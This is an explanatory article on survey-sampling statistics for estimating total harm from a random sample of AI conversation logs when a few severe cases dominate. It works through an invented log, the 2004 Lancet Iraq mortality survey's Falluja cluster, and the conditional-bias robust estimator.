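# Estimating total harm from a sample of AI conversations when a few severe cases dominate

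## The problem: a total that rests on a few severe conversations

Estimating total harm from a sample of AI conversations is a problem in survey sampling, the branch of statistics that infers facts about a population from a part of it. The population here is a deployment log, the stored record of conversations or agent runs between an AI system and its users. (In an agent run, the system carries out a task in steps, often with access to tools.) An auditor cannot read every conversation in a log of millions, so the auditor reads a random sample, scores each conversation for the severity of the harm associated with it, and estimates the total from those scores. Most conversations score zero. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few severe conversations account for most of the total, because it then depends on whether the sample includes one of them.

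AI developers already sample their logs at scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used language models to rate conversations on a four-point scale (none, mild, moderate, severe) for several ways an assistant can disempower a user, such as confirming a delusion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 700,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from two weeks of March 2026, and about 200,000 for each of three earlier models.

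### Why a total, and in what units

Most figures from this kind of work are rates. A rate is the right number for comparing two models, but it leaves out how much people use them. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, fewer than one in a thousand. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they calculate, that is about 76,000 a day. In October 2025 OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, described the mental health conversations that trigger safety concerns as "extremely rare". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same company's figures as head counts: 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning or intent. (Those are people in distress, not people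 whom ChatGPT harmed, and a harm audit would have to tell the two apart.)

Rates and totals can also move in opposite directions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates total harm from exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, and from harm per unit of exposure. If use grows faster than harm per conversation falls, total harm rises even though each conversation is safer. This may already have happened to some extent. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

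Over a similar period, the worst single losses seem to have grown. Trout and colleagues give examples that run from an airline chatbot that made up a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blames false AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions. If that continues, they argue, rare and severe events could come to dominate expected loss. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and a handful of court cases is weak evidence for a trend. Even without such a trend, a few cases can make up most of the total harm, and anyone who has to pay for harm, or weigh it against the cost of preventing it, needs to know that total.

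Estimating total harm requires scores that can be meaningfully added, and most severity ratings can't be. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates reported incidents from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. The paper treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that a 5 is worse than a 4 but by no defined amount. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents rate 1 and only 10 rate 5. If we add the ratings as if they were amounts, the ten incidents rated 5 contribute 50 points, while those rated 1 contribute 1,166. If we instead count each 5 as 1,000 and leave the other ratings alone, those ten incidents make up most of the total. So how much a few cases dominate depends partly on the scale, and choosing the scale means deciding how many minor harms equal one grave one, which statistics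 cannot settle.

Even a count that ignores severity can rest on very few records. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for conversations in 2025 in which an AI system encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users. They found twelve matching entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the entries concerned individual people, so the other six accounted for nearly all the instances.

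### An invented log

The *example log* is a made-up set of 10,000,000 conversations. Of these, 100,000 are mild and score 1 each, 1,000 are severe and score 1,000 each, and the rest score 0. The mild conversations add 100,000 to the total and the severe ones add 1,000,000, so the true total harm is 1,100,000. The severe conversations are 0.01% of the log and account for 91% of the harm.

The auditor, who knows none of this, draws a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations, in which every possible set of 10,000 is equally likely. Each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, called its inclusion probability. Its design weight is one divided by that probability, or 1,000, so each sampled conversation represents itself and 999 others that nobody read. To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies each sampled score by its weight and adds up the results. Statisticians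 call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

The sample will contain about 100 mild conversations, and that number will not vary much from one draw to the next. The severe ones are the trouble. The expected severe count, written λ, is the average number of severe cases in a sample of the chosen size, and here it is 10,000 × 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 1. An average of one leaves a lot of room:

| Severe conversations in the sample | Chance | Estimated total harm (truth: 1,100,000) |
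|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | about 100,000 |
| 1 | 37% | about 1,100,000 |
| 2 | 18% | about 2,100,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | about 3,100,000 or more |

Each severe conversation in the sample raises the estimate by a million. The auditor's estimate is close to the true total a little more than a third of the time, and less than a tenth of it just as often.

Survey statisticians judge such an estimate from the design-based view, which treats the log and its 1,000 severe conversations as fixed. Beaumont, Haziza and Ruiz-Gazen write in *A unified approach to robust estimation in finite population sampling* that "only the sample inclusion indicators are random", meaning that chance affects only which conversations are sampled. The auditor therefore needs no theory of how harm comes about. Statisticians define accuracy by the estimates the auditor would get by drawing the sample over and over from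 the same log. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true total. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Mean squared error is their average squared distance from the true total, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

In the example log, the weighted sum has no bias, since its errors cancel over all possible samples. But its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1,000,000, nearly as large as the total itself. A plainly absurd rule, which scores every severe conversation as 0 and projects only the mild ones, gives estimates near 100,000 in every sample, with a bias of −1,000,000. The mean squared errors of the two rules differ by about a tenth of a percent, so an auditor who cared only about mean squared error would have almost no reason to prefer the rule that counts the severe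 harm. This matters whenever a method is recommended mainly for its lower mean squared error.

### Influential cases

A sampled case is influential if including it or leaving it out changes the estimate greatly. Deroyon and Favre-Martinoz (2018), in *Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods*, stress that influence depends on how the sample was drawn, the quantity being estimated and the estimator, as well as on the case itself. A severe conversation that every possible sample contains has no influence in this sense, however high its score, because it can never be missing. But an ordinary case can be influential if its weight is large.

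Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, faces the second kind. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that estimates the daily share of views going to content that breaks a given policy. The system is more likely to sample posts that many people saw and posts to which a model gives a high risk score, and it uses weights to correct for this. A violating post with a low risk score is unlikely to enter the sample, but counts for a lot if it does. The system flags estimates that a few such posts dominate, and when a figure moves enough to raise an alert, policy experts check the most influential posts before anyone accepts the change as real.

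How the auditor should treat a severe conversation in the sample depends on what kind of extreme value it is. Deroyon and Favre-Martinoz distinguish representative from non-representative outliers, following a 1986 paper by Chambers. A non-representative outlier is either wrong or unique. If the labeller mistook a scene from a novel for a real plan to hurt someone, the score is wrong and the remedy is to correct it. If the conversation came from a one-off accident that could not have recurred elsewhere in the log, its score is right but it represents no other conversation, and survey statisticians usually set its weight to 1. In the example log, it would then add 1,000 to the estimate instead of 1,000,000.

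A representative outlier is an extreme value that is correct and probably has others like it among the unread conversations. Statistics Netherlands' *Representative outliers* treats both parts of this definition as assumptions. The assumption that there are others is harder to check, because the evidence for it lies in the unread conversations. It is still a good default, because if the log held only one such conversation, a sample of one in a thousand would have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. An auditor who wants to call a severe case unique should be able to point to something in the case itself that makes it so. Looking shocking beside the rest of the sample is not enough, because every severe case in a log like this one will look that way.

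In 37% of draws from the example log, the sample contains no severe case. The auditor then has nothing to classify and can't tell from the sample whether the log contains any severe harm. Beaumont and colleagues note that nothing done at the estimation stage can protect against influential cases outside the sample.

### Why ordinary robust statistics do not help

Many statistical methods resist extreme values, the most familiar being the median. In the example log, the median severity score is 0, and so is the mean after discarding the highest 2% of scores. Both figures correctly describe the typical conversation but are useless for estimating total harm.

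*A method of determining the winsorization threshold* (Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont, 2015) explains why classical methods for handling outliers are poorly suited to estimating a population total. Those methods treat an outlier as the product of another process or a measurement error, and try to describe the remaining values as if it were not there. A survey of a finite population aims to estimate the sum over everything in it, including outliers, so a method that is almost immune to extreme values tends to have a large bias.

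Limiting the influence of outliers can do more harm as the sample grows. Zhang, Haziza and Chen (2023), in *Robust Imputation in the Presence of Influential Units in Surveys*, simulated a survey in which 5% of the population were outliers, all on the high side, and half of the sampled answers were missing. They filled in the missing answers with either ordinary regression or a robust regression at its standard setting, which limits the influence of points far from the fitted line. With samples of 100, the robust method underestimated the total by 12.7% on average, but its mean squared error was only 75% of the ordinary method's. With samples of 500, it still underestimated the total by 12.8%, and its mean squared error rose to 256% of the ordinary method's. The larger sample made the ordinary estimate steadier but didn't reduce the robust method's bias. Deleting the outliers before fitting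 also did worse than ordinary regression with samples of 500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that the deleted values were unique, with none like them among the missing answers.

The simulation concerns missing answers in a survey, and its outliers are far more common than one in ten thousand, but the reason for the failure also applies here. When an estimator's resistance to extreme values is fixed, it has a bias that reading more conversations does not remove.

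### How heavy the tail is

Every severe conversation in the example log scores exactly 1,000, so the only uncertainty is how many of them the sample includes. A real log can be harder to audit because some severe cases may be a hundred times worse than others, and the worst may be far worse than any in the sample.

The tail index, α, measures how quickly large severities become rare. In the Pareto distribution, the standard model of such data, the share of cases above a high level is inversely proportional to that level raised to the power α. Doubling the level halves the share if α is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2. When α is smaller, the few largest cases make up more of the total. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) states that the model's variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and that its mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less.

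The total harm in any actual log is finite, but Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on the ground that they often fit the data better. In practice, the average does not settle as data accumulate, because an occasional new case is large enough to shift it. Chen and Wang collect estimates of the tail index from other fields, including 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear power accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Harm from conversations need not behave like any of these, but assuming a well-behaved tail is a strong claim, and a sample with one severe case or none cannot support it.

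### Five ways to respond

The simplest response is to keep the unbiased estimate and report how far off it could be. A second is to limit the influence of the most extreme sampled cases, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. Statisticians developed the conditional-bias estimator for this purpose in business surveys, where a few very large firms can dominate a total as severe conversations do here. An auditor who has past data, or a model of the tail that there is reason to trust, can use it to supply information that a single sample lacks. The auditor can also change the sampling so that conversations more likely to be severe are more likely to be read. Finally, the auditor can report rates and bounds for each level of severity instead of a single total.

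## Keep the unbiased estimate and report its spread

The case for keeping the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is stronger than its erratic behaviour in the example log suggests. The reported spread is the weak part, because the auditor has to compute it from the same sample, and a sample that missed the severe conversations gives a spread that is far too small.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let yᵢ be the severity score of conversation i and πᵢ its inclusion probability. The estimate of the total is

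T̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sampled conversations.

We can prove that T̂ is unbiased by writing it as a sum over the whole log, T̂ = Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ, where Iᵢ is 1 if conversation i is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. Only Iᵢ changes from one sample to the next, and its average over all possible samples is πᵢ, by definition. Each term therefore averages πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = yᵢ, and these add up to the true total.

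The proof assumes nothing about the scores, so most can be zero and one can be larger than all the others combined. It does require every conversation to have some chance of selection, a condition Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) call first-order design positivity in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*.

The variance also depends on πᵢⱼ, the chance that conversations i and j are both in the sample:

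V(T̂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) (yᵢ/πᵢ)(yⱼ/πⱼ), summed over all pairs in the log, with πᵢᵢ = πᵢ.

For a simple random sample of n conversations from N, this reduces to

V(T̂) = N² (1/n − 1/N) v,

where v is the variance of the scores across the log. In the example log v is about 100, and nearly all of it comes from the severe conversations, since a score of 1,000 adds a million times as much to a sum of squares as a score of 1. The variance of the estimate is then about 10¹², hence its standard deviation, or standard error, of about 1,000,000.

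The auditor doesn't know v, so they use the variance of the sampled scores instead. This variance estimate is also unbiased, as long as every pair of conversations has some chance of being sampled together. Standard designs usually meet this condition, but Dagdoug and Haziza name systematic sampling as the notable exception. An auditor who takes every thousandth conversation from a log sorted by time can never draw two neighbouring conversations. If the starting point is random, the estimated total is still unbiased, but the usual variance estimate is biased.

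### What the auditor gains

The errors in an unbiased estimate average out over repeated audits. Suppose the auditor samples a new log each month for a year, and each log has the same make-up as the example log. The true total for the year is 13,200,000. Because the twelve errors are independent, the standard error for the year is only √12 times the monthly one, or about 3,500,000. That is 26% of the total, compared with 91% for a single month.

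Bias does not cancel across months. The rule that scores every severe conversation as 0 matches the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's mean squared error for one month, but over twelve months its errors add up to −12,000,000, and its mean squared error is twelve times that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) covers the related case of averaging estimates from repeated samples of one unchanging population. Averaging the estimates from twelve independent samples of the example log would give a standard error of about 290,000.

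An unbiased estimate is useful to a regulator who adds up audits over time or across companies, because the errors in separate audits tend to cancel. It is much less useful to someone who must decide from a single audit whether to withdraw a product, because there are no other audits to offset its error.

The estimates for fraud, self-harm and every other category also sum to the estimate for all harm, and the monthly estimates sum to the yearly one, because each conversation keeps the same weight in every estimate. Trimming extreme cases separately in each category generally breaks this, and the auditor then has to explain why the parts of a published table don't sum to its total.

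Finally, the unbiased estimate requires no cut-off, so two auditors with the same sample and the same scores will get the same answer. Any rule that limits large values requires someone to choose the limit, and a lower limit means less reported harm. That is an awkward choice to leave to a developer auditing its own product. The severity scale also involves judgement, but the auditor can settle it before drawing the sample, without knowing how heavy the tail is.

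### The interval on the example log

The usual 95% interval, called a Wald interval, extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the estimate. The results below are for samples from the example log with the typical 100 mild conversations.

| Severe conversations in the sample | Estimate | Estimated standard error | 95% interval | Contains 1,100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 to 120,000 | No |
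| 1 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | −860,000 to 3,060,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 2,100,000 | 1,410,000 | −670,000 to 4,870,000 | Yes |

The interval contains the true total in about 63% of samples instead of 95%. Nearly all the misses occur in the 37% of samples with no severe conversation.

The failures are also hard to notice. When a sample contains no severe case, both the estimate and its estimated standard error are too low, and the standard error is about a hundredth of its true value. An auditor who reported "100,000, give or take 20,000" from such a sample would seem precise. The variance estimate is still unbiased, because it is around 10⁸ in 37% of samples and 10¹² or a multiple of it in the rest, and its average is the true variance.

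With one, two or three severe conversations, the interval contains the true total but extends below zero, even though no score is negative. The auditor can raise the lower end to the harm already found in the sample, which removes the impossible negative totals but adds little information. Oddly, the interval excludes any total below 80,000 before the auditor finds a severe conversation, but includes zero once the auditor has found one.

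An auditor who keeps this estimate should at least publish the number of severe conversations it is based on. Reporting "1,100,000, of which 1,000,000 comes from one conversation" gives readers a much better idea of the estimate's reliability than the standard error alone. When the number is zero, the auditor should also report an upper bound on how many severe conversations the log could contain, which requires a different calculation.

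### How many severe cases a normal interval needs

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies using it, because a sum of many contributions is approximately normal when none of them dominates. *General forms of finite population central limit theorems* (Li and Ding, 2016) presents a version, due to Hájek, for simple random samples from a fixed population. In this version, the estimate becomes normal as the population and the sample grow if a certain ratio approaches zero. The numerator is the largest squared distance of any value from the population mean, and the denominator is the variance of the values times the sample size (or the number of unsampled units, if that is smaller).

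In the example log, the largest squared distance is about 1,000,000, the variance is 100 and the sample size is 10,000, so the quantity is about 1. For this log, it equals 1/λ, where λ is the expected number of severe cases.

Li and Ding also give a sharper condition for counts. The number of sampled units of a given kind approaches a normal distribution if and only if its variance grows without limit. The variance of the severe count here is about λ, so reading more conversations helps only to the extent that it adds severe ones. Suppose the log grew tenfold and the auditor read ten times as many conversations, or 100,000, but severe conversations became ten times rarer. Then λ would still be 1, and the sample would still miss every severe case 37% of the time.

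A limit theorem doesn't specify how large a sample must be for the approximation to be good enough. The usual rule of thumb is Cochran's rule, under which a two-sided 95% interval for the mean of a positively skewed population is reasonable when the sample size exceeds 25 times the squared skewness (Kott and Levine, 2024, *Exploring a skewness conjecture*). Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. In the example log, it is about 100,000 / 1,000 = 100. The auditor would therefore need about 25 × 100² = 250,000 conversations, 25 times as many as they read.

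A sample of that size would contain 25 severe conversations on average. This matches the 25 in the rule because the skewness is about 1/√p when equally severe cases account for nearly all the variation and make up a small share p of the log. The rule then requires a sample larger than 25/p, which would contain more than 25 severe conversations on average.

For the example log, the interval improves with the sample size like this:

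| Conversations read | Expected severe count (λ) | True standard error | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 450,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 310,000 | 93% |
| 250,000 | 25 | 200,000 | 94% |

Even at 250,000, about 5% of the intervals lie entirely below the true total and only about 1% lie entirely above it, so when an interval misses the true total, it usually understates the harm. The intervals are also still wide, extending about 35% of the total in each direction.

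*Cochran's rule for simple random sampling* (Sugden, Smith and Jones, 2000) derives the rule from the Edgeworth expansion, which adjusts the normal approximation for skewness. It also extends the rule to intervals whose standard error is estimated from the sample, as the auditor's is.

The rule is easy to misuse because the auditor doesn't know the skewness of the log. If the 10,000 conversations already read include 100 mild cases and no severe ones, the sample skewness is only about 10. The rule then requires a sample of about 2,400, so 10,000 seems more than enough. Cochran's rule is therefore useful for planning an audit, given some outside idea of how rare severe cases are, but it is a poor check on a finished audit. If severities follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 or less, the skewness is infinite and no sample size satisfies the rule.

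The way the auditor draws the sample also affects whether the estimate is approximately normal. *Low-Order Inclusion Probabilities Do Not Determine Asymptotic Normality* (Chen, 2026) compares simple random sampling with a design that picks one block at random from a list in which every pair of units shares exactly one block. Both designs have the same inclusion probabilities for single units and for pairs, so the estimate has the same mean and variance under each, as the formulas above show. Yet on the same sequence of populations, the sample total approaches a normal distribution under simple random sampling and a right-skewed exponential distribution under the block design. An auditor who draws conversations in ready-made batches can therefore have a correct variance formula but no justification for using 1.96.

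*Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome* (Chen, Kiesel and Woody, 2026) studies such intervals in experiments where chance decides who receives a treatment. One of its examples is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, in which a single person accounts for about a third of the residual variation in second-year medical spending. The paper proves that if half the subjects receive the treatment, a nominal 95% interval contains the true effect at least about 42% of the time in large experiments. With unequal groups, that figure can fall as low as the smaller group's share of the subjects.

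The theorem doesn't cover surveys, but a variant of the example log gives a similar result. If all 1,000,000 points of severe harm came from one conversation instead of 1,000, the interval would contain the true total only when the sample included that conversation. That would happen in about one sample in 1,000.

### One cluster in Falluja

The 2004 *Lancet* study of deaths in Iraq had this problem. That September, researchers visited 33 randomly chosen places and interviewed about 30 neighbouring households in each. The sample totalled 988 households with 7,868 residents. The researchers asked about births and deaths since January 2002, and compared mortality in the 14.6 months before the March 2003 invasion with the 17.8 months after it. Each cluster of households represented one thirty-third of the population, or about 739,000 people.

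One cluster was in Falluja, probably the most violent city in Iraq at the time. It accounted for 53 of the 142 deaths recorded after the invasion and 52 of the 73 violent ones. The results with and without it, with 95% intervals in parentheses, were:

| | Without Falluja | With Falluja |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year after the invasion (5.0 before it) | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.2) | 12.3 (1.4 to 23.2) |
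| Risk of death relative to before the invasion | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.3) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.2) |
| Excess deaths | 98,000 (8,000 to 194,000) | about 200,000 more |

The researchers used the 98,000 as their main estimate and excluded Falluja from it as an extreme outlier. They had reasons to doubt the Falluja measurement. Carrying a GPS unit there could have got the interviewers killed, so they chose the starting point by estimating distances. Of the 52 households they visited, 23 were abandoned, and the families who remained may have had fewer or more deaths than the absent ones.

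But they did not think the Falluja cluster was a fluke, because they suspected that a random sample of 33 places in Iraq would probably include one or two devastated ones. Their sample had missed other badly damaged cities, such as Ramadi and Najaf. Sadr City had seen Baghdad's heaviest fighting, but the cluster there fell in an unscathed neighbourhood. So, measurement doubts aside, Falluja was an outlier that represented other devastated places, and leaving it out gave it a weight of zero. In a statement quoted in *Lancet roundup and literature review*, the researchers acknowledged that the cluster makes the true toll "far more likely to be on the high-side of our point estimate".

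In Slate, Fred Kaplan wrote of the survey's range from 8,000 to 194,000: "This isn't an estimate. It's a dart board." The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Civilian deaths* replies that values near the middle of the range are more likely than those at the ends, and that with Falluja included there was little chance of a toll below 100,000. Kaplan had a point about precision, but reporting such a wide interval was honest about the spread, and even this interval excludes zero.

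*Civilian casualties*, a section of the UK's Iraq Inquiry report, records that Bill Kirkup, the UK Department of Health's lead on health in Iraq, called the Falluja projection "bizarre" because 200,000 deaths would be nearly 28% of the city's population. But the researchers had projected from the cluster to the 739,000 people it represented, not all of whom lived in Falluja, and 200,000 is 27% of that number. The figure is startling because thirty households represent 3% of the country's population. Kirkup also raised a broader doubt, that cluster sampling may not suit a country where some places have seen far more violence than others. This is harder to answer, because 33 clusters were too few when harm was so concentrated.

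With Falluja included, the interval for the post-invasion death rate runs from 1.4 to 23.2, which contains the pre-invasion rate of 5.0. David Kane, then at Harvard, argued that the survey therefore could not rule out a fall in mortality. The journal's comments on his paper, reproduced in *Lancet Comments on My Article* (2008), reject this argument because it uses the interval for the post-invasion death rate to judge the interval for the relative risk.

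A plainer reason, from Daniel's *Alice in Wonderland and the Lancet study* (2007), is that finding an extremely violent place can't be evidence that fewer people died. The Falluja cluster adds uncertainty only upwards, since a cluster that pulled the average down as far would need a negative death rate. Treating the uncertainty as symmetric also produces the interval from −860,000 to 3,060,000 in the example log.

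The survey's interval for relative risk avoids it, running from 1.6 to 4.2 with Falluja included. The researchers obtained the interval by bootstrapping, recomputing the estimate on many new samples drawn at random from the original clusters. This method produces an asymmetric interval when the data are asymmetric. Bootstrapping would not have helped if the survey had missed Falluja, because resampling can't produce a devastated cluster that the original sample lacks.

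The 98,000 estimate was also later repeated without its qualification. Three of the original researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006). Its opening sentence gives the earlier result as "nearly 100 000 deaths" and doesn't mention the cluster left out.

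## Limit the influence of the most extreme sampled cases

The Iraq researchers could count the Falluja cluster at full weight or leave it out. Survey statisticians also have methods that keep an extreme case in the estimate but limit how much it can change the total. One of these, the conditional-bias estimator that Beaumont and colleagues published in 2013, works with most sampling designs that statistical agencies use. It also partly addresses the worry that an auditor could control the reported harm by choosing the cut-off, because the auditor computes the correction from the sample using a rule with no adjustable settings.

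### Conditional bias

The conditional bias of a case is the average error of the estimate over all the samples that contain it. Each of the 1,000 severe conversations in the example log adds 1,000,000 to the estimate in every sample that includes it. The other 9,999 conversations in such a sample are a random draw from the rest of the log, and together they add about 1,099,000 on average. So the estimate averages about 2,099,000 over these samples, and the severe conversation's conditional bias is about 999,000.

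The general formula follows the same steps. If conversation i is in the sample, the chance that conversation j is in it too is πᵢⱼ/πᵢ. Averaging the Horvitz–Thompson estimate over the samples that contain i, and subtracting the true total, gives

Bᵢ = Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ) − 1) yⱼ, summed over the whole log.

If the auditor is certain to read conversation i, then πᵢ is 1 and πᵢⱼ equals πⱼ, so every term is zero, as it should be for a case that is always in the sample. The influence function, the usual measure in robust statistics, lacks this property. For a mean, it is the distance between a value and the mean, so an extreme case has a large influence even when the auditor was certain to read it. Beaumont and colleagues give this as a reason for using conditional bias instead.

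The formula is simplest under Poisson sampling, in which the auditor makes a separate random decision about each conversation. (This would suit a log that is still growing, because the auditor can decide on each conversation as it arrives.) The decisions are independent, so πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ for any two different conversations, and only i's own term remains:

Bᵢ = (dᵢ − 1) yᵢ, where dᵢ is the design weight.

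With a weight of 1,000, the conditional bias is 999,000 for a severe conversation, 999 for a mild one and 0 for a harmless one. The auditor can calculate these values exactly because the weight and score of every sampled conversation are known.

In stratified random sampling, the auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a simple random sample from each. If stratum h holds N_h conversations and the auditor reads n_h of them, a conversation in it has conditional bias

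Bᵢ = N_h/(N_h − 1) × (N_h/n_h − 1) × (yᵢ − Ȳ_h),

where Ȳ_h is the stratum's mean score. A simple random sample of the whole log is the special case of a single stratum. For the example log, the formula gives about 998,900 for a severe conversation, 889 for a mild one and −110 for a harmless one. The last figure is negative because the sample size is fixed, so each harmless conversation takes a place that a harmful one might have had.

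A conversation's influence depends on its sampling weight as much as its score. If the auditor reads half of a stratum of high-risk conversations, a severe conversation there with a score of 1,000 has a conditional bias of at most about 1,000. If the same conversation ends up by mistake in a stratum where the auditor reads only one in 1,000, its conditional bias is about 999,000. Statisticians call such a case a stratum jumper. Favre Martinoz and colleagues report that it isn't unusual for 5% to 10% of the units in a business survey to be stratum jumpers.

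The auditor doesn't know the stratum mean, so they use the sample mean and replace N_h/(N_h − 1) with n_h/(n_h − 1). The resulting estimate, B̂ᵢ, is unbiased over the samples that contain the case. The auditor could use the sample median instead of the mean, but the choice between an ordinary and a robust estimate made little difference in Beaumont and colleagues' simulations.

### Splitting the error into conditional biases

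Conversations outside the sample also contribute to the error. Under Poisson sampling, the split is exact. A sampled conversation counts for dᵢyᵢ when it should count for yᵢ, which adds (dᵢ − 1)yᵢ to the error. An unsampled one counts for nothing, which adds −yᵢ. These are the conditional biases of the two kinds of case, so

T̂ − T = Σ (dᵢ − 1) yᵢ over the sampled conversations − Σ yᵢ over the unsampled ones,

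where T is the true total. Under simple random sampling the split is only approximate, but the discrepancy is tiny. Cardot, De Moliner and Goga (2018), in *Conditional bias robust estimation of the total of curve data by sampling*, show that it equals the error of the estimate divided by N − 1. In a log of 10 million conversations, an error of 1,000,000 would leave about 0.1 of a point unexplained.

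Suppose a Poisson sample from the example log contains one severe conversation and 100 mild ones, the expected numbers. The error then splits as follows:

| | Sampled | Unsampled |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 × 999,000 = 999,000 | 999 × (−1,000) = −999,000 |
| Mild | 100 × 999 = 99,900 | 99,900 × (−1) = −99,900 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 |

The two columns cancel, so the estimate is exactly right. But the auditor can adjust only the first column, because nobody has scored the unsampled conversations. If the auditor reduces the 999,000 in the first column, the −999,000 in the second doesn't change, and the estimate comes out too low. The method introduces this bias to reduce the error in samples that contain more severe conversations than expected.

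### Capping the largest contributions

Beaumont and colleagues limit the contributions in the first column with the Huber function, a standard tool of robust statistics. It leaves a number alone if it lies between −c and c, and otherwise moves it to the nearer of those two limits:

ψ(z) = z if |z| ≤ c, c if z > c, and −c if z < −c.

The robust estimate replaces each estimated conditional bias in the sample with its capped version:

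T̂_R = T̂ − Σ B̂ᵢ + Σ ψ(B̂ᵢ).

When c is very large, this is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Lowering c shrinks the largest contributions first. In a simple random or stratified sample, capping only on the high side gives essentially an estimator that Kokic and Bell published in 1994. They chose its cut-offs to minimise the mean squared error, and suggested using data from earlier rounds of the same survey to do so.

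### A rule that makes the cut-off unnecessary

Beaumont and colleagues choose c by a different criterion, which needs only the current sample. They pick the value that minimizes the largest absolute conditional bias of the *corrected* estimate.

Write Δ for the whole correction, so that T̂_R = T̂ + Δ. The same Δ applies whichever sampled case we consider, so the estimated conditional bias of case i after the correction is B̂ᵢ + Δ. The correction therefore shifts all the estimated conditional biases by the same amount, without changing the distances between them. The one furthest from zero must be either the smallest, B̂min + Δ, or the largest, B̂max + Δ. Its distance from zero is as short as possible when these two are equally far from zero on opposite sides:

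−(B̂min + Δ) = B̂max + Δ, which gives Δ = −½ (B̂min + B̂max).

The conditional-bias estimator is therefore

T̂_R = T̂ − ½ (B̂min + B̂max).

The cut-off c and the Huber function have both dropped out, so the auditor never has to compute c. Beaumont and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on splitting the error either. The same argument applies to any estimator that adds a correction to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

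For a simple random sample in which some conversations score zero, the correction is approximately

Δ ≈ −½ (N/n − 1) (y_max − 2ȳ),

where y_max is the highest score in the sample and ȳ the sample mean. In a log like the example, ȳ is tiny compared with y_max. In practice, then, the auditor takes the unbiased estimate and subtracts half of what the single worst conversation contributed to it. The second-worst conversation has almost no effect on the size of the correction. The correction also lowers the estimate whenever the worst score is more than twice the mean, so in a skewed log it practically always reduces the reported harm.

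### The estimator on the example log

In a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations with one severe conversation and 100 mild ones, the sample mean is 0.11. The largest estimated conditional bias is about 999,000, for the severe conversation, and the smallest is about −110, for each harmless one. Half their sum is about 499,400, and subtracting this from the estimated total of 1,100,000 gives about 600,600. The next table also shows samples with no severe conversations and with two, each with 100 mild ones.

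| Severe conversations in the sample | Unbiased estimate | Error | Conditional-bias estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | −91% | 99,500 | −91% |
| 1 | 1,100,000 | 0% | 600,600 | −45% |
| 2 | 2,100,000 | +91% | 1,600,700 | +46% |

No sample of this log is more typical than the one with one severe conversation. For that sample, the unbiased estimate is exact and the robust estimate is 45% too low. When the sample has no severe conversations, the unbiased estimate is already far too low, and the correction lowers it by half a percent. The correction helps only when the sample contains two or more severe conversations, which happens in about 26% of draws.

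The correction is about half a million whether the sample contains one severe conversation or five. The first severe conversation therefore raises the estimate by about half a million instead of a million, but each additional one still raises it by about a million. The smaller first increase makes the estimate less erratic, though still far from stable.

These results depend heavily on the choice of criterion. The correction halves the severe conversation's estimated conditional bias to about 499,550, but changes that of each of the 9,899 harmless conversations from −110 to about −499,550. This is an improvement under a criterion that minimises the largest value, regardless of how many conversations are at each end. Favre Martinoz and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in a simulation with an artificial skewed population of 100 units, where the correction greatly reduced the influence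 of the most extreme units and slightly increased that of most others.

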